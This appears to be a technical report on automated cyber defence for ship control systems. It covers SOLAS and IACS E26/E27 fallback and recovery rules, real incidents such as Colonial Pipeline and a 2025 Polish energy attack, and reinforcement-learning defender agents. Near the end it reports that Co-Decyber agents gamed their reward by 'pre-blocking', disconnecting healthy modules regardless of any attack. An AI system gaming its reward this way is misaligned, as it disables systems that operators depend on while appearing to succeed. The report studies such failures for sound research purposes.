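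The reactor shut down automatically because its designers had decided years earlier that low water should stop it. This is sensible in a nuclear plant. A reactor that has shut down still needs cooling, but it is much safer than one running short of water, and other power stations can usually make up the lost electricity. By contrast, a ship that loses its engine in a channel has no equivalent backup.

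At Colonial Pipeline, by contrast, people decided to shut down the pipeline. Joseph Blount, then the chief executive, told a US Senate committee in June 2021 that an employee had found a ransom note on an office network computer shortly before 5 a.m. on 7 May and told the control centre supervisor, who ordered a halt. Staff began the shutdown at about 5.55 and had stopped all 5,500 miles of pipeline by 6.10. Blount said the aim was to keep the malware from reaching the control network. CNN reported at the time, citing people briefed on the matter, that the company had also worried about billing its customers. The company began to restart the pipeline on 12 May, and deliveries took several more days to return to normal.

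The ransomware turned out to have struck only the office network, so the staff had stopped a pipeline whose controls still worked. The precaution was defensible, because at 6 a.m. they could not know how far the intruders had got. But it shows that equipment may still be stopped on suspicion when people make the decision. The staff could, however, contribute their knowledge of the pipeline. Abruptly halting a long column of moving fuel can send a damaging pressure surge along the pipe, so operators shut down pumps and close valves in a planned order.

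The supervisor could stop the pipeline without waiting for the chief executive. Blount told the senators that every employee had the authority to stop work. A company that delegates this authority to its staff could in principle delegate some of it to software. Restarting was much harder. In May 2022 the federal pipeline safety regulator, PHMSA, proposed a penalty of nearly $1 million, partly because Colonial had not prepared adequately for shutting down and restarting by hand, which PHMSA said had added to the disruption when the pipeline stayed out of service. Stopping the pipeline took only 15 minutes, so a faster defender would have done very little to reduce the disruption.

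### Warning the bridge before propulsion stops

The officer on a ship's bridge may have a good reason to keep the engine running that nobody in the engine room can see. Regulation 31 of SOLAS chapter II-1, on machinery controls, addresses this.

On ships built on or after 1 July 2004, automation systems must warn the officer of the watch before the propulsion slows or shuts down, early enough for the officer to assess the navigational situation. The systems may slow or stop the engine to protect it, but they must give the officer a chance to intervene manually unless intervening would cause the engine or propulsion equipment to fail totally within a short time. The regulation gives the example of overspeed, which can destroy an engine in seconds.

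Regulation 31 also covers failures of the remote control, through which the bridge commands the engine. A failure must set off an alarm. The propeller must keep its set speed and direction until somebody has taken local control, unless the flag state (the country where the ship is registered) considers this impracticable. Under SOLAS, the ship therefore keeps moving by default when the remote control fails, but the bridge must also have an emergency stop that is independent of the remote control.

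These provisions appear to be current. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency responsible for SOLAS, adopted amendments in May 2026, but they concern the chapters on radio and navigation, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026). The trade association British Marine reports that the rules on steering and propulsion are being revised, partly because modern equipment often combines the two. The revision covers part C of chapter II-1, which contains regulation 31, so that regulation's wording could change.

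Regulation 31 does not mention cyber attacks, but a defender that can stop the engine is hard to distinguish from any other automation system that can. It makes sense to apply the regulation to defenders too, because the officer needs the warning whatever the reason for the stop. A defender would then have to announce the stop and give the officer time to override it. It could rarely rely on the exception, because a sign of intrusion such as a suspicious laptop does not usually mean that the engine is about to fail. If the engine is about to fail, the overspeed trip should stop it anyway.

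### Fallback and local control under E26

Clause 4.4.4 of E26, by contrast, seems at first to favour stopping equipment. When a cyber incident impairs a system's ability to provide its intended service, the system must fall back to a minimal risk condition, which IACS explains as "bring itself in a stable, stopped condition". It must do so as soon as the incident is detected, and within a time that keeps the ship safe.

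The details of the clause are broader than this definition. The system may stop completely or enter another safe state, but it may also disengage, transfer control to another system or a person, or compensate in some other way. In its explanation of the clause, but not in the requirement itself, IACS adds that the right condition can depend on the weather, what has happened and the phase of the voyage, such as entering or leaving port or sailing in open sea. The shipyard must specify a safe state for each control function, but E26 does not expressly require a different one for each phase.

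In front of the surveyor, the yard must expose the systems to at least a denial-of-service attack, which floods a network with traffic until legitimate messages no longer get through. IACS's example of a safe response is even further from stopping equipment. The system keeps "maintaining its outputs to essential services" while the crew controls and monitors the equipment by other means, so an engine controller would keep the engine running.

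The word "stopped" in the requirement is therefore best read as one possible outcome, not as a duty to stop the machinery. A literal reading would make E26 conflict with regulation 31, which keeps the propeller at its set speed when remote control fails. It would also let an attacker stop the ship by flooding its network. The wording is still unfortunate, because a supplier who relied on the first sentence alone could design a propulsion controller that stops the engine whenever its network fails.

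After a fallback, the crew may need the independent local controls, which clause 4.4.2 of E26 ties to regulation 31. If these controls connect to a network, they need their own security zone. The yard tests them by disconnecting them from every network and then operating the machinery. Without such controls, "transferring control to a human operator" would achieve little, because the operator's screen could fail along with the system it was meant to replace.

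### The same stop in open sea and in a harbour approach

Suppose a flood of network traffic cuts the engine's speed controller off from the lever on the bridge, and the controller responds by stopping the engine.

Stopping a ship's engine may be acceptable in open sea. If the nearest shallow water is 20 nautical miles downwind and the ship drifts at two knots, the crew has about ten hours before reaching it. An engineer can walk to the local controls, check that the engine is sound and restart it. Stopping it may even be the cautious choice if an intruder might otherwise change the engine's speed, although a ship drifting in heavy seas can roll dangerously.

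In a harbour approach, the same stop leaves the crew only minutes to respond. A ship 30 metres wide in the middle of a 200-metre channel has 85 metres of water on each side. At eight knots, on a heading five degrees off the line of the channel, it reaches the edge in about four minutes. The rudder also loses much of its effect because the propeller no longer pushes water past it. The crew can drop an anchor or call a tug if one is near, but they may not have time to diagnose the controller and restart the engine.

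Here the safer fallback is to hold the last ordered speed, sound the alarm and hand over to an engineer at the local controls, as regulation 31 prescribes for a failure of remote control. This works only briefly, because the ship will soon have to slow down or turn. Ships usually have engineers on duty in the engine room for arrivals and departures, so someone should be near the controls. If the intruder is already changing the engine's speed, the last order is no longer trustworthy, and the officer may have to use the emergency stop even in the channel.

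The table gives plausible fallbacks for four systems. They are illustrations, since E26 leaves the choice to the supplier and the shipyard.

| Affected system | Open sea | Harbour approach |
|---|---|---|
| Engine speed control | Hold the speed or stop after a warning; an engineer takes local control | Hold the speed; an engineer takes local control at once |
| Engine cooling control | Run the pumps at full flow; slow the engine if it overheats | Run the pumps at full flow; warn the bridge before any slowdown |
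| Steering control | Switch to the standby control; slow down if that fails too | Switch to the standby control at once; send crew to steer locally |
| Ballast pumps | Stop | Stop |

Stopping is a workable fallback in both columns only for the ballast pumps, because the ship can usually do without them for a while. For the other three systems, the fallback depends on where the ship is, and a network defender does not normally have that information. It could read the ship's position from satellite navigation, but attackers can falsify that signal. A switch that the officer sets when the ship is entering confined waters would be cruder but probably more reliable, provided the crew remember to use it.

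### Automatic fallback and the passive detector

Clause 4.4.4 of E26 requires a fallback as soon as a cyber incident is detected, while clause 4.3.1 requires intrusion detectors to stay passive. If an intrusion detector detects the incident, E26 seems to both require and forbid an automatic reaction.

The two clauses fit together if the affected system triggers its own fallback. Under clause 4.4.4, the system brings "itself" into the safe condition when an incident compromises its ability to do its job. A speed controller can detect that commands from the bridge have stopped arriving or that its processor is overloaded. It then falls back because it has lost something it needs, much as a safety system trips on a measurement, without having to determine whether an attacker or a broken cable is responsible. The intrusion detector watches the network from outside and reports suspected intrusions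 to a person.

The prescribed test supports this reading. It uses a denial-of-service attack, which causes a loss of service that the controller can observe directly, so the yard can run the test on a ship that has no intrusion detector. Since detectors are optional, E26 could hardly make a mandatory fallback depend on them. The response plan also prioritizes actions that need neither a shutdown nor local control, which would make little sense if every alert had to trigger a fallback.

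A detector's alert could be considered the moment an incident is first "detected", in which case waiting for the system itself to register the incident loses valuable time. An intruder who sends well-formed commands may slow the engine or close a valve without impairing the controller in any way it can detect. The controller would keep carrying out the intruder's commands, and nothing would intervene until a physical limit tripped or the crew noticed. IACS seems to have accepted this gap to avoid the false stops that active detectors would cause.

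An automated defender may therefore warn the engineer that the speed controller is under attack, recommend the prepared fallback and record what happens, while the engineer decides whether to start the fallback. Letting the defender send the stop command on its own suspicion is hard to justify under E26 unless the classification society has accepted the defender as part of the control system and the yard has specified and tested the resulting safe state.

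### Ships without a crew

All of this assumes an engineer is on board. IACS describes independent local control as a fundamental principle for "manned vessels", where people can handle failures by operating the machinery from nearby. It allows classification societies to consider systems "with different concepts" case by case, but does not explain what should replace the engineer.

IMO's International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code) offers a partial answer. It covers cargo ships with functions that run autonomously or that people operate from a remote operations centre, usually ashore. It entered into force as a non-mandatory code on 1 July 2026, according to U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026). These ships must still comply with SOLAS, according to IMO's *New international framework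 will regulate ships operating with little or no human*. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that IMO plans to adopt a binding version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

The code's term for a safe state is "fallback state". A ship should enter it when it can no longer stay within its operational envelope, the approved description of what it can safely do and where. Designers should define the state beforehand, assess its risks and make it possible to test. The ship need not stop in this state, which IMO elsewhere describes as continued operation at reduced performance. If a single system such as the cooling controller fails but the ship can still sail safely within its envelope, this is a "degraded state" under the code, not a fallback state. An automated defender that stopped the ship because one controller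 was under attack would go further than the code recommends.

Every ship should also have a human master, who may work from the remote centre if nobody is on board. The master should be able to intervene when necessary, and whoever controls navigation should be able to override the autonomous system immediately, through a simple device that is independent of it. The ship should raise an alert when it enters a fallback state or detects that it needs to.

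These provisions work poorly if the attacker has taken over the remote centre, because orders that appear to come from the ship's master are then no longer trustworthy. Here the code recommends a separate mechanism that safely isolates the centre and shuts down its communications and control. The ship should then enter a fallback state until it can reach a secure centre, unless somebody can take control from another location, which "may include the MASS itself". Contact with the compromised centre should resume only after somebody has ensured and validated its security. If a security incident only cuts communications, the ship should also enter a suitable fallback state and be able to remain in it.

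This is the clearest support in the ship rules for software that acts on a security problem without waiting for a person, who may be unreachable or an impostor. It supports only a prepared response, in which the designers choose the fallback state in advance and the flag state reviews it before certifying the ship. The code does not specify who or what should trigger the isolation, and a false alarm could cut a legitimate master off from the ship.

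An attacker who cannot break into the ship's controls might also jam its radio link to make it fall back in a busy shipping lane. The code recommends that connectivity survive any single failure, and that more than one fallback state be available if the risk assessment calls for it. It also recommends that the ship be able to anchor autonomously or by remote command during a fallback. Anchoring does not work in deep water, so designers still need different fallbacks for different parts of the voyage.

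Local control on a crewless ship could therefore mean either controls at the machinery for engineers who come aboard later, or an onboard controller that can bring the ship into its fallback state without help from shore. Controls at the machinery are useful for recovery but too slow for a harbour approach. The code moves towards the onboard controller, but it also calls for ships to follow the SOLAS machinery requirements, which include the local controls of regulation 31. An owner who wants to omit these controls would need the flag state to grant an exemption or accept an equivalent arrangement, and to record it on the ship's SOLAS certificate.

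If the flag state accepts an onboard controller as the equivalent, the reasoning behind clause 4.4.2 suggests that the controller should be independent of the normal control system and in its own security zone. Otherwise an intruder who compromised the normal controls could also compromise the fallback, with no engineer on board to take over.

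## Restoring and restarting controllers

Unlike isolation, recovery changes a controller's program, settings or memory, so a mistake can outlast the attack.

### How recovery can cause an accident

If an intruder has altered the program of a cargo ship's cooling controller and a defender loads a clean copy while the engine is running, the controller stops regulating the valve until the new program starts. Until then, the valve's position depends on how the manufacturer designed the controller's outputs. IACS's *Cyber resilience of on-board systems and equipment* (UR E27, 2023) requires a system to be able to set its outputs to a predetermined state if an attack prevents normal operation. That state can be no power, the last known value or a fixed value. If the valve closes when it loses power, choosing no power would cut off the engine's cooling. The requirement covers only interruptions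 that result from an attack, so the shipyard should check separately what the outputs do when the defender causes the interruption.

A restarted controller can also have an incorrect record of the equipment around it. On a ship with two generators running, a power controller that has lost its record of the second may treat the first as overloaded and disconnect large electrical loads, including a thruster that the crew is using to dock. IACS warns that an unexpected restart of one component in an integrated system can make the whole system behave unpredictably.

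Intruders often spend days or weeks in a network before they do any damage, so a backup made during that time may contain their changes. Software can confirm that a backup has not changed since it was stored, but not that it was clean at the time. An older backup is more likely to be clean, but it lacks the changes engineers have made since.

Recovery can also destroy evidence. If the crew wipes a drive, investigators may never learn how the intruder got in, and the restored system may still have the same weakness. IACS therefore advises owners to get outside help, where appropriate, to preserve evidence while they restore the equipment. E27 requires systems to log backups, restorations and configuration changes, but resetting a controller may erase a log stored only on that controller.

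### The four capabilities in clause 4.5.3

Under clause 4.5.3 of E26, every computer-based system within its scope must be able to shut down in a controlled way, reset, roll back and restart from a clean copy. Each of these actions is safe only if the rest of the ship is ready for it.

A controlled shutdown turns a system off through its software. Connected systems first complete or cancel any unfinished data exchanges, and the system then ends its processes and closes its connections. Before anyone shuts down the cooling controller, the engine should be off or an engineer should be regulating the cooling by hand. Other systems must also be able to distinguish a planned gap in data from a dangerous reading, which the safety systems at the Hatch nuclear plant could not do. A hard shutdown cuts the power instead and can corrupt files. IACS accepts that a hard shutdown may be a reasonable precaution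 in some incidents, but prefers a controlled one for integrated systems.

A reset shuts the system down, clears its memory and returns its devices to their initial state. Nothing else on the ship may depend on what was in that memory, such as a temperature setting the engineer entered that morning or a record of which pump is running. The engineer should write these values down before the reset and keep the equipment under local control until she has entered them again. On some equipment, a "factory reset" also deletes the control program, so the controller can do nothing until somebody loads a new one.

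A roll-back returns the system to an earlier configuration, which must still match the equipment connected to it. Suppose that since the last backup an engineer has replaced a temperature sensor that measured up to 100 °C with one that measures up to 150 °C. Both sensors send the temperature as a percentage of full scale. At 90 °C the new sensor sends 60%, which the controller would read as 60 °C under the old configuration. It would then reduce the cooling of an engine that was already hot. The engine's safety system should intervene, but the roll-back would have created a new danger. Whoever orders a roll-back must therefore know what has changed on the ship since the backup, including the machinery.

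The fourth capability is to restart from a fresh image, a complete copy of the software and data, held where the system can read but not alter it. An intruder who controls the system cannot easily corrupt that copy. The restart must be quick enough for the service the system provides, and must not leave connected systems in an unsafe or inconsistent state. While a steering controller restarts, for example, a standby unit or a person at the local controls must steer. The intruder's way in must also be closed, because a fresh image usually has the same passwords and weaknesses as the system it replaces.

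Before delivery, the yard must demonstrate to the classification society that the suppliers' recovery procedures work, unless the society accepts tests from the equipment's certification. Clause 4.5.3 only requires the yard to show that manuals or procedures exist for shutdown, reset and restoration. A ship could therefore pass without anyone having restarted its controllers in the combinations a real attack would require.

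### Recovery objectives and the recovery plan

Clause 4.5.1 requires the owner to have a recovery plan, with paper copies on board and ashore. The plan must be easy for the crew and outside specialists to understand, and it must contain an up-to-date network diagram, the current configuration of every component, and a list of the people responsible for restoring each failed system. The tools and software needed for recovery on board must also be kept there.

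The plan must also specify a recovery time objective (RTO) and a recovery point objective (RPO). IACS defines the RTO as the time required to recover the necessary communication links and processing capabilities. In other industries the term usually means the longest acceptable recovery time, and an owner has good reason to treat it as a limit here too. The RPO is the longest period for which the ship can tolerate an absence of data. In practice it determines how often the crew must make backups.

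For example, an owner might set an RTO of two hours and an RPO of 24 hours for the cooling controller. The crew backs up the controller's settings every midnight, and an attacker corrupts them at 6 p.m. An engineer needs ten minutes to fetch the backup, 40 to load it and 30 to check the result, so the controller is back after 80 minutes, within the RTO. The ship loses 18 hours of changes, which is within the RPO, but the engineer must re-enter any changes made since midnight, such as an alarm limit adjusted at noon. With weekly backups, the ship could lose up to seven days of changes and exceed the RPO.

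A ship that meets both objectives may still be unable to sail. The RTO covers computers and communications, but an engine that overheated during the attack may need hours of inspection or repair. Meeting the RPO also does not ensure that a backup is clean. A crew that makes a backup every night but keeps only the last seven has no clean copy if the intruder made changes ten days ago. E26 requires the owner to decide how long to keep backups but sets no minimum.

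Owners must also consider keeping offline backups, which an intruder cannot reach through the network. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team, describes a file-destroying script that attackers used against a Polish manufacturer in December 2025. The script's list of targets included files ending in .bak and .bkp, which are common extensions for backups.

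Under E26, the plan must explain how to restore a failed system without disrupting the redundant, independent or local controls that have taken over from it. If an engineer is regulating the cooling valve by hand, the restored controller must not take control of the valve as soon as it starts. It could first run with its outputs disconnected while she compares its readings with the gauges. She would hand over control once the valve position it would command matches the real one. The plan must also give priority to operating and navigating the ship, so restoring a damaged controller may have to wait until the ship is out of the channel.

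### Who may start a recovery

IACS clause 4.5.3 specifies what a system must be able to do, but not who may order it to do it. The procedures are written for people, since documentation on all four operations must be available to "onboard personnel", and E27 requires the supplier to provide instructions "allowing the user" to carry them out. IACS also expects responsible personnel to consider the consequences of a recovery action, such as wiping a drive, before taking it.

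Clause 4.5 does not forbid software from starting a recovery, and listing the people responsible for restoring a system does not mean that they must carry out every step by hand. Many controllers already restart themselves when a built-in timer detects that their program has frozen. E27 also requires suppliers to explain how to apply approved security patches both manually and "via an automated process". It therefore allows for software that installs changes people have already approved.

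Clause 4.3.1 requires intrusion detectors to be passive, so they may not restart a controller. Someone on board must accept the connection of any remote user, including a recovery program ashore. During remote maintenance, authorised personnel must be able to interrupt the work at any time and roll back to a safe configuration. The supplier must confirm in writing that it has tested an update before anyone installs it remotely. A recovery program that runs on board, separately from the detector, faces the fewest explicit restrictions.

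IMO's *Guidelines on Maritime Cyber Risk Management* (2026), which are recommendations, advise companies to prepare recovery strategies, train employees in recovery every year and analyse the root cause of each incident. They do not address whether software may start the recovery.

An owner who wants to automate recovery therefore faces no prohibition but has no explicit permission either. The easiest arrangement to defend is for software to save the logs, check the backup and list the settings that have changed, while an engineer decides when to load the backup. Automating these preparations would shorten the recovery without letting software change a controller while the engine depends on it.

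### A test of reversibility

People often call a defensive action reversible because software can undo the command. A stricter test would require a yes to each of these questions:

1. Can the defender restore the prior state, including settings and any memory the equipment needs?
2. Can it do so before the process reaches a dangerous condition?
3. Has the crew rehearsed the restoration on this equipment?
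4. Does the physical process also return to where it was?

E26 does not include such a test, but it supports parts of one by requiring the owner to test backups regularly and hold drills. After delivery, a surveyor has to watch the restore procedures again only at a special survey, and only if the systems have changed.

If the engine overheats five minutes after its cooling fails, for example, a 20-minute restoration comes too late, even if it works perfectly. In some simulators for training agents, restoration is a single action, but on a ship somebody also has to find the right backup copy and check the machinery.

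The table applies the test to five actions on the example ship, with plausible rather than measured times.

| Action | Prior state | Time to restore | Rehearsal | Physical process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the laptop's network port | Restorable | Seconds | Easy | Unaffected, unless the laptop was doing necessary work |
| Isolate the machinery zone | Restorable after the crew compares settings on both sides | Minutes | Possible in port | Returns if local control has kept the engine within its limits |
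| Restart the cooling controller with the engine off | Restorable if somebody has saved the settings | Minutes | Possible in port | Nothing to reverse |
| Reload the cooling controller with the engine running | Restorable only from a clean and current copy | An hour or more, with checks | Risky at sea; possible on a simulator | May not return if the engine overheats first |
| Reset a controller to factory settings | Program restorable from a backup; logs probably lost | An hour or more | Possible on a spare controller | Depends on what the controller was operating |

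The two entries for the cooling controller show that the same restart command can be reversible in port but not at sea. A defender would need to know whether the engine was running before treating a restart as reversible.

### Recovery at a Polish heat and power plant

On 29 December 2025 attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a large heat and power plant and the manufacturer mentioned above. They also attacked a smaller heat and power plant that supplies about 50,000 residents. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, describes the attack on the smaller plant. The Record reports that the other attacks were formally attributed to Russia's Federal Security Service in July, but the investigators did not attribute the one on the smaller plant.

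The attacker broke into a wind farm and used its cellular router to enter the regional grid operator's private mobile network. There he found that a controller at the heat and power plant still had its default password, and he used that controller to reach the plant's others. He explored the plant's network between 18 and 25 December and returned at about 5.30 a.m. on the 29th.

At about 7 a.m. the steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down. Plant staff told the investigators that the attacker had switched the Siemens controllers to "stop" and set a password that blocked changes to their program or operating state. He also reset seven serial device servers, which connect older equipment to the network, and three network switches. He changed their passwords and gave them unreachable network addresses to slow the recovery.

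The staff began restoring the plant at about 7.30. They reset the affected controllers to factory settings and loaded backups of the control programs. The outage was short, and no customers lost heat or electricity.

The recovery was also riskier than the staff knew. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, so the plant at first blamed them for the shutdown. The attacker remained in the network until about 10.10, more than two and a half hours after the recovery began, and could have stopped the restored controllers again. CERT Polska describes no second shutdown. The backups evidently worked, but if the attacker had altered the programs during his first visit, restoring a backup made after that visit could have brought his changes back.

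The factory resets also erased the controllers' logs, and Siemens confirmed that nobody could recover them. The investigators had to reconstruct the attack from network records, the mobile operator's logs and staff statements, which took more than three months. Restoring heat in midwinter was probably worth losing the logs, but the plant could have preserved some of them by storing copies elsewhere.

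Software could have done several things sooner than the staff. It could have raised an alarm on 21 December, when the compromised controller began scanning the plant's network, and isolated that controller. Isolating it might have cut the plant's data link to the grid operator, but the turbine could probably have kept running. On the morning of the attack, software could have reported that the stop commands came over the network, which would have cast doubt on the theory that the contractors had made a mistake. It could also have checked the backups against stored fingerprints before the staff loaded them.

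Other steps needed people. Without the attacker's password, a recovery program could not have restarted the controllers over the network. Somebody almost certainly had to connect directly to the ten devices with unreachable addresses. The attacker also damaged the storage of the controller he had used to get in, and that controller would not start even after a factory reset. Restarting the turbine required someone to judge whether it was fit to run, because a steam turbine that stops while hot can warp if it cools unevenly.

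The damage at the wind and solar farms was harder to repair remotely. At most of them, the attacker loaded corrupted firmware, a device's basic software, into the controllers that link the site to the grid operator, which made the controllers restart endlessly. At two sites, the attacker deleted files from protective relays, which then could not restart. The substations normally have no staff, so technicians probably had to travel to them. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* warns that devices unable to verify their firmware can suffer permanent damage, in which case recovery depends on spare parts.

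Recovery software that always restored the highest version number would also have chosen the corrupted firmware, which was labeled 13.5.3.0, higher than any version that CERT Polska lists at the affected sites. Checking the manufacturer's digital signature is a better safeguard, but none of the controllers that supported this check had it switched on, and a known flaw let attackers bypass it.

Automatic defence did work that day on the large plant's computers. Security software detected a malicious program altering decoy files and stopped it on more than 100 machines where it was already running. Containing the malware did not require restarting a turbine or identifying which controller program was sound. The wind and solar farms kept generating electricity without their data links, so their operators did not need to risk a hasty automatic repair.

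## How learned agents choose containment actions

A learned agent isolates a ship's cooling controller because isolating similar controllers earned it high scores in training. Its behaviour on a real ship therefore depends on how well the simulator and the scoring represented real ships.

### Learning by trial and error

At each step of reinforcement learning, the agent uses its policy to choose an action, such as isolating the cooling controller, based on an observation, such as a list of the devices that have raised alerts and those it has already isolated. The simulator then computes what the network and the attacker do next and returns a numerical reward or penalty. An episode ends when one side wins or time runs out, and the next one starts with a fresh network.

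At first the agent acts almost at random. Over thousands of episodes, the training algorithm makes the actions that led to high total rewards more likely. Training takes place in a simulator because learning this way on a real ship would mean stopping the engine to find out what happens.

The algorithm maximises the sum of future rewards, but later rewards count for less. It multiplies a reward that arrives *k* steps later by γ^*k*, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1. Suppose γ is 0.9, and isolating a controller carries a penalty of 1 point now but prevents a loss of 10 points three steps later. The loss counts as 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 points today, so the agent learns to isolate. If the designer had set the penalty for isolation at 8 points, the agent would learn to let the attack continue. The agent learns about engines only from these point values and the simulator.

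### A simulated ship control system

BMT, a British maritime engineering company, and the data science firm ADSP built IPMSRL, a simulator for training automated cyber defenders. It represents an integrated platform management system, which the crew of a ship or submarine uses to monitor and control propulsion, power, steering and firefighting. Wilson, Menzies and colleagues describe the simulator and the agents they trained in it in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Operational Technology Cyber Security* (2024).

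In the simulated network, critical nodes represent the propulsion system and the chilled-water plants, while ordinary nodes include operator consoles, local panels, controllers and network switches. The attacker infects one ordinary node, advances through up to twelve attack stages there and spreads to neighbouring nodes. Each infected node then attacks independently, so an infection the defenders miss early soon becomes hard to remove.

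The defenders learn of the attack mainly through alerts, which reach them with a probability the researchers set. An alert shows how far the infection had progressed at that moment and does not update afterwards. A defender can also discover a node's true condition by acting on that node.

At each step a defender chooses one of four actions. "Contain" takes a node out of service and stops the infection from spreading from it. "Eradicate" removes the infection, "recover" returns the node to operation, and "wait" does nothing. On critical nodes, the defender can choose only "recover" or "wait".

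The defenders win and earn 1 point if no node is infected or contained before the 50th step. They lose 1 point as soon as the attacker infects a critical node. Any other outcome is a draw worth 0 points. They also receive smaller penalties along the way, such as for containing a healthy node or leaving a clean one out of service. Acting on a badly infected node carries a larger penalty than acting on one in the early stages of infection, which encourages the defenders to respond quickly.

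Wilson and colleagues compared two ways of training a pair of defenders with proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that changes a policy in small steps to keep training stable. The algorithm uses a "critic", a second neural network that estimates how promising the current situation is. In one version each defender had its own critic, and in the other they shared one. A win scored 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. The pair with the shared critic reached an average score of 1 after 800,000 training steps, while the other pair had reached 0.966 after a million.

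The quality of the alerts mattered far more:

| Probability that an alert gets through | Average outcome | Average steps per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4963 | 50.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5463 | 43.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.7913 | 23.0 |
| 0.75 | 0.9772 | 5.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.9962 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 0.9995 | 3.3 |

Wilson and colleagues say that the defenders won more than 97.5% of episodes when three quarters of the alerts got through, but they treat the average outcome as a win rate. A draw counts as half a win, so an average of 0.9772 is consistent with any win rate between about 95.4% and 97.7%.

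The draws are more troubling than this small discrepancy. Defenders that received no alerts drew almost every episode, perhaps by containing nodes blindly. On a ship, such a draw could leave consoles and controllers out of service until help arrives, but it would still score as half a victory.

### What the simulated ship leaves out

IPMSRL takes some account of physical consequences. The researchers based its penalties on an analysis of how failures affect a generic control system, so an infected controller carries a larger penalty than an infected console. But the penalties are fixed, and the simulator doesn't model physical processes such as water heating up or an engine slowing down. It doesn't model a voyage either, so containing the propulsion controls carries the same penalty in open sea as in a narrow channel.

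It also has no crew, so nobody can take over at the local controls and no technician plugs in a laptop for legitimate maintenance. Alerts can go missing, but every alert that arrives comes from a real attack. The defenders therefore get no practice at telling a technician's mistake from an intrusion, which they would need to do to avoid false containment.

The four actions are also much less specific than the ones on a ship. E26 expects an isolated zone to keep its primary functionality, whereas "contain" takes a node out of service. "Recover" could mean any of the operations in clause 4.5.3 of E26 (a controlled shutdown, a reset, a roll-back or a restart from a clean copy) or simply reconnecting a healthy controller. Learning when to recover a node does not teach an agent which of these is safe while the engine is running.

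A step is also an abstract unit of time. The simulator can delay the effect of an action, but winning in 3.3 steps doesn't show whether the defenders would act fast enough to save an overheating engine. An episode ends as soon as the attacker reaches the propulsion system, so the agents never practise responding after that point, when a fallback matters most.

Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that simulators differ from real systems and call for more realistic simulators. Their results show that agents can learn a sensible order of actions from incomplete alerts, but not that the agents can protect a moving ship.

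### Two days on a real vehicle

The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment moved a trained agent from the simulator to a Milrem THeMIS, a tracked unmanned vehicle that Ukraine uses to evacuate casualties and clear routes. Madsen, Grov and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring reinforcement learning for incident response in autonomous military vehicles*, tasked the agent with getting the vehicle to its destination in time while an attacker tampered with the vehicle's components. They assumed that another system had already detected each attack.

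In the first experiment, the attacker could switch the brake, the generator or the high-voltage system on or off. The agent could switch components back or do nothing. It gained a point for each step in which the vehicle was driving and another for leaving a driving vehicle alone, but lost 10 for interfering with one. When the vehicle was stationary, the agent lost a point per step, or two if it did nothing. It gained 50 points when the vehicle reached its destination. The second experiment added false data on heading, noise and trajectory, which the agent could correct.

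The team trained two kinds of agent. One used Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every situation. The other used a deep Q-network, which replaces the table with a neural network. In a simple simulator, training took less than half a minute for the Q-learning agent and about 23 minutes for the deep Q-network. A single episode took one to two minutes in the vehicle's own simulator, which runs in real time, so the team trained the agents in the simple simulator and then transferred them.

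Madsen and colleagues judged both agents successful, but the results were modest. The route took 800 steps to drive, and the limit was 1,800. With a 10% chance of attack, the deep Q-network needed an average of 1,587 steps in the first experiment and 1,742 in the second. Its average rewards were −108 and −262, whereas an undisturbed drive would have earned about 1,650. Each average comes from only three episodes. Madsen and colleagues compared the agents only with random choice, and a short playbook that switched each tampered component back might have done at least as well.

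The tests on the vehicle lasted two days, and the first was spent mainly on debugging. The agent's commands reached the vehicle and changed the right settings. But attacks and responses followed each other so fast that the vehicle lurched between accelerating and braking. Its tracks also took a moment to respond to each command, a delay that was absent from the simulator. The team did not measure whether the agent completed its mission. The trial is good evidence that a policy trained in a simple simulator can operate real equipment. The jerky driving also shows that a policy can't learn to handle mechanical delays in a simulator that lacks them, and similar switching could damage a ship's engine.

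### The truck convoy

Cambridge Consultants, a British technology firm, modelled the purpose of the journey more fully, but only in simulation. *Towards autonomous cyber-defence*, by Cheah, Stone and colleagues, describes Co-Decyber, a group of agents that defends a military convoy in which an automated truck follows a human-driven one. The attacker takes over a module on the lead truck's network and sends false positions to divert the convoy.

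Each agent has a narrow job. Some block messages or disconnect a module, another cuts the module's power, and another resets the navigation system. Where several agents protect the same module, a higher-level agent chooses between their proposals. In the harder version of the attack, the defenders must first cut off the false messages and then reset the navigation system. The system rejects positions far from its current estimate, so once it has accepted false positions, it will reject the true ones.

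The reward depends only on the outcome of the journey. A truck that arrives on time with its cargo earns 5 points, a late one with its cargo earns 4, and one without its cargo earns 2. A truck that never arrives earns nothing.

An isolation agent and a reset agent together earned the full 5 points for one truck in most versions of the attack. In the exception, the attack came from one of the two GPS modules, but the isolation agent disconnected a distance sensor. The compromised module stayed connected, and the truck earned no points. On a real road, losing that sensor could also have caused a collision.

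The agents' responses in the successful runs are also questionable. According to Cheah and colleagues, the reset agent reset the navigation regardless of what it observed, and the isolation agent disconnected the truck's media module even when the detector had reported nothing. The team had noticed this behavior earlier and called it "pre-blocking". Every agent learned early on to disconnect modules at the start, before an attack could begin.

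An agent can score well under this reward by pre-blocking, or disconnecting healthy modules in advance, because there is no penalty for doing so as long as the truck arrives. The team varied the training data to discourage this and plans to add a reward for keeping systems available. A ship's defender with the same kind of reward might isolate the machinery zone in port, never reconnect it, and still score well because no attack would succeed.

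Training was also unreliable. The team tried 50 combinations of training settings at a time, and often only one produced a good agent. An owner who retrained a defender after replacing some equipment could not assume the new version would be as good as the old one.

### The end of the UK programme

IPMSRL and Co-Decyber were part of Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD), a research programme that the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) funded until March 2025. The programme aimed for "full auto" defence of military platforms. Its lead contractor, the engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash, awarded more than 100 tasks worth over £20 million.

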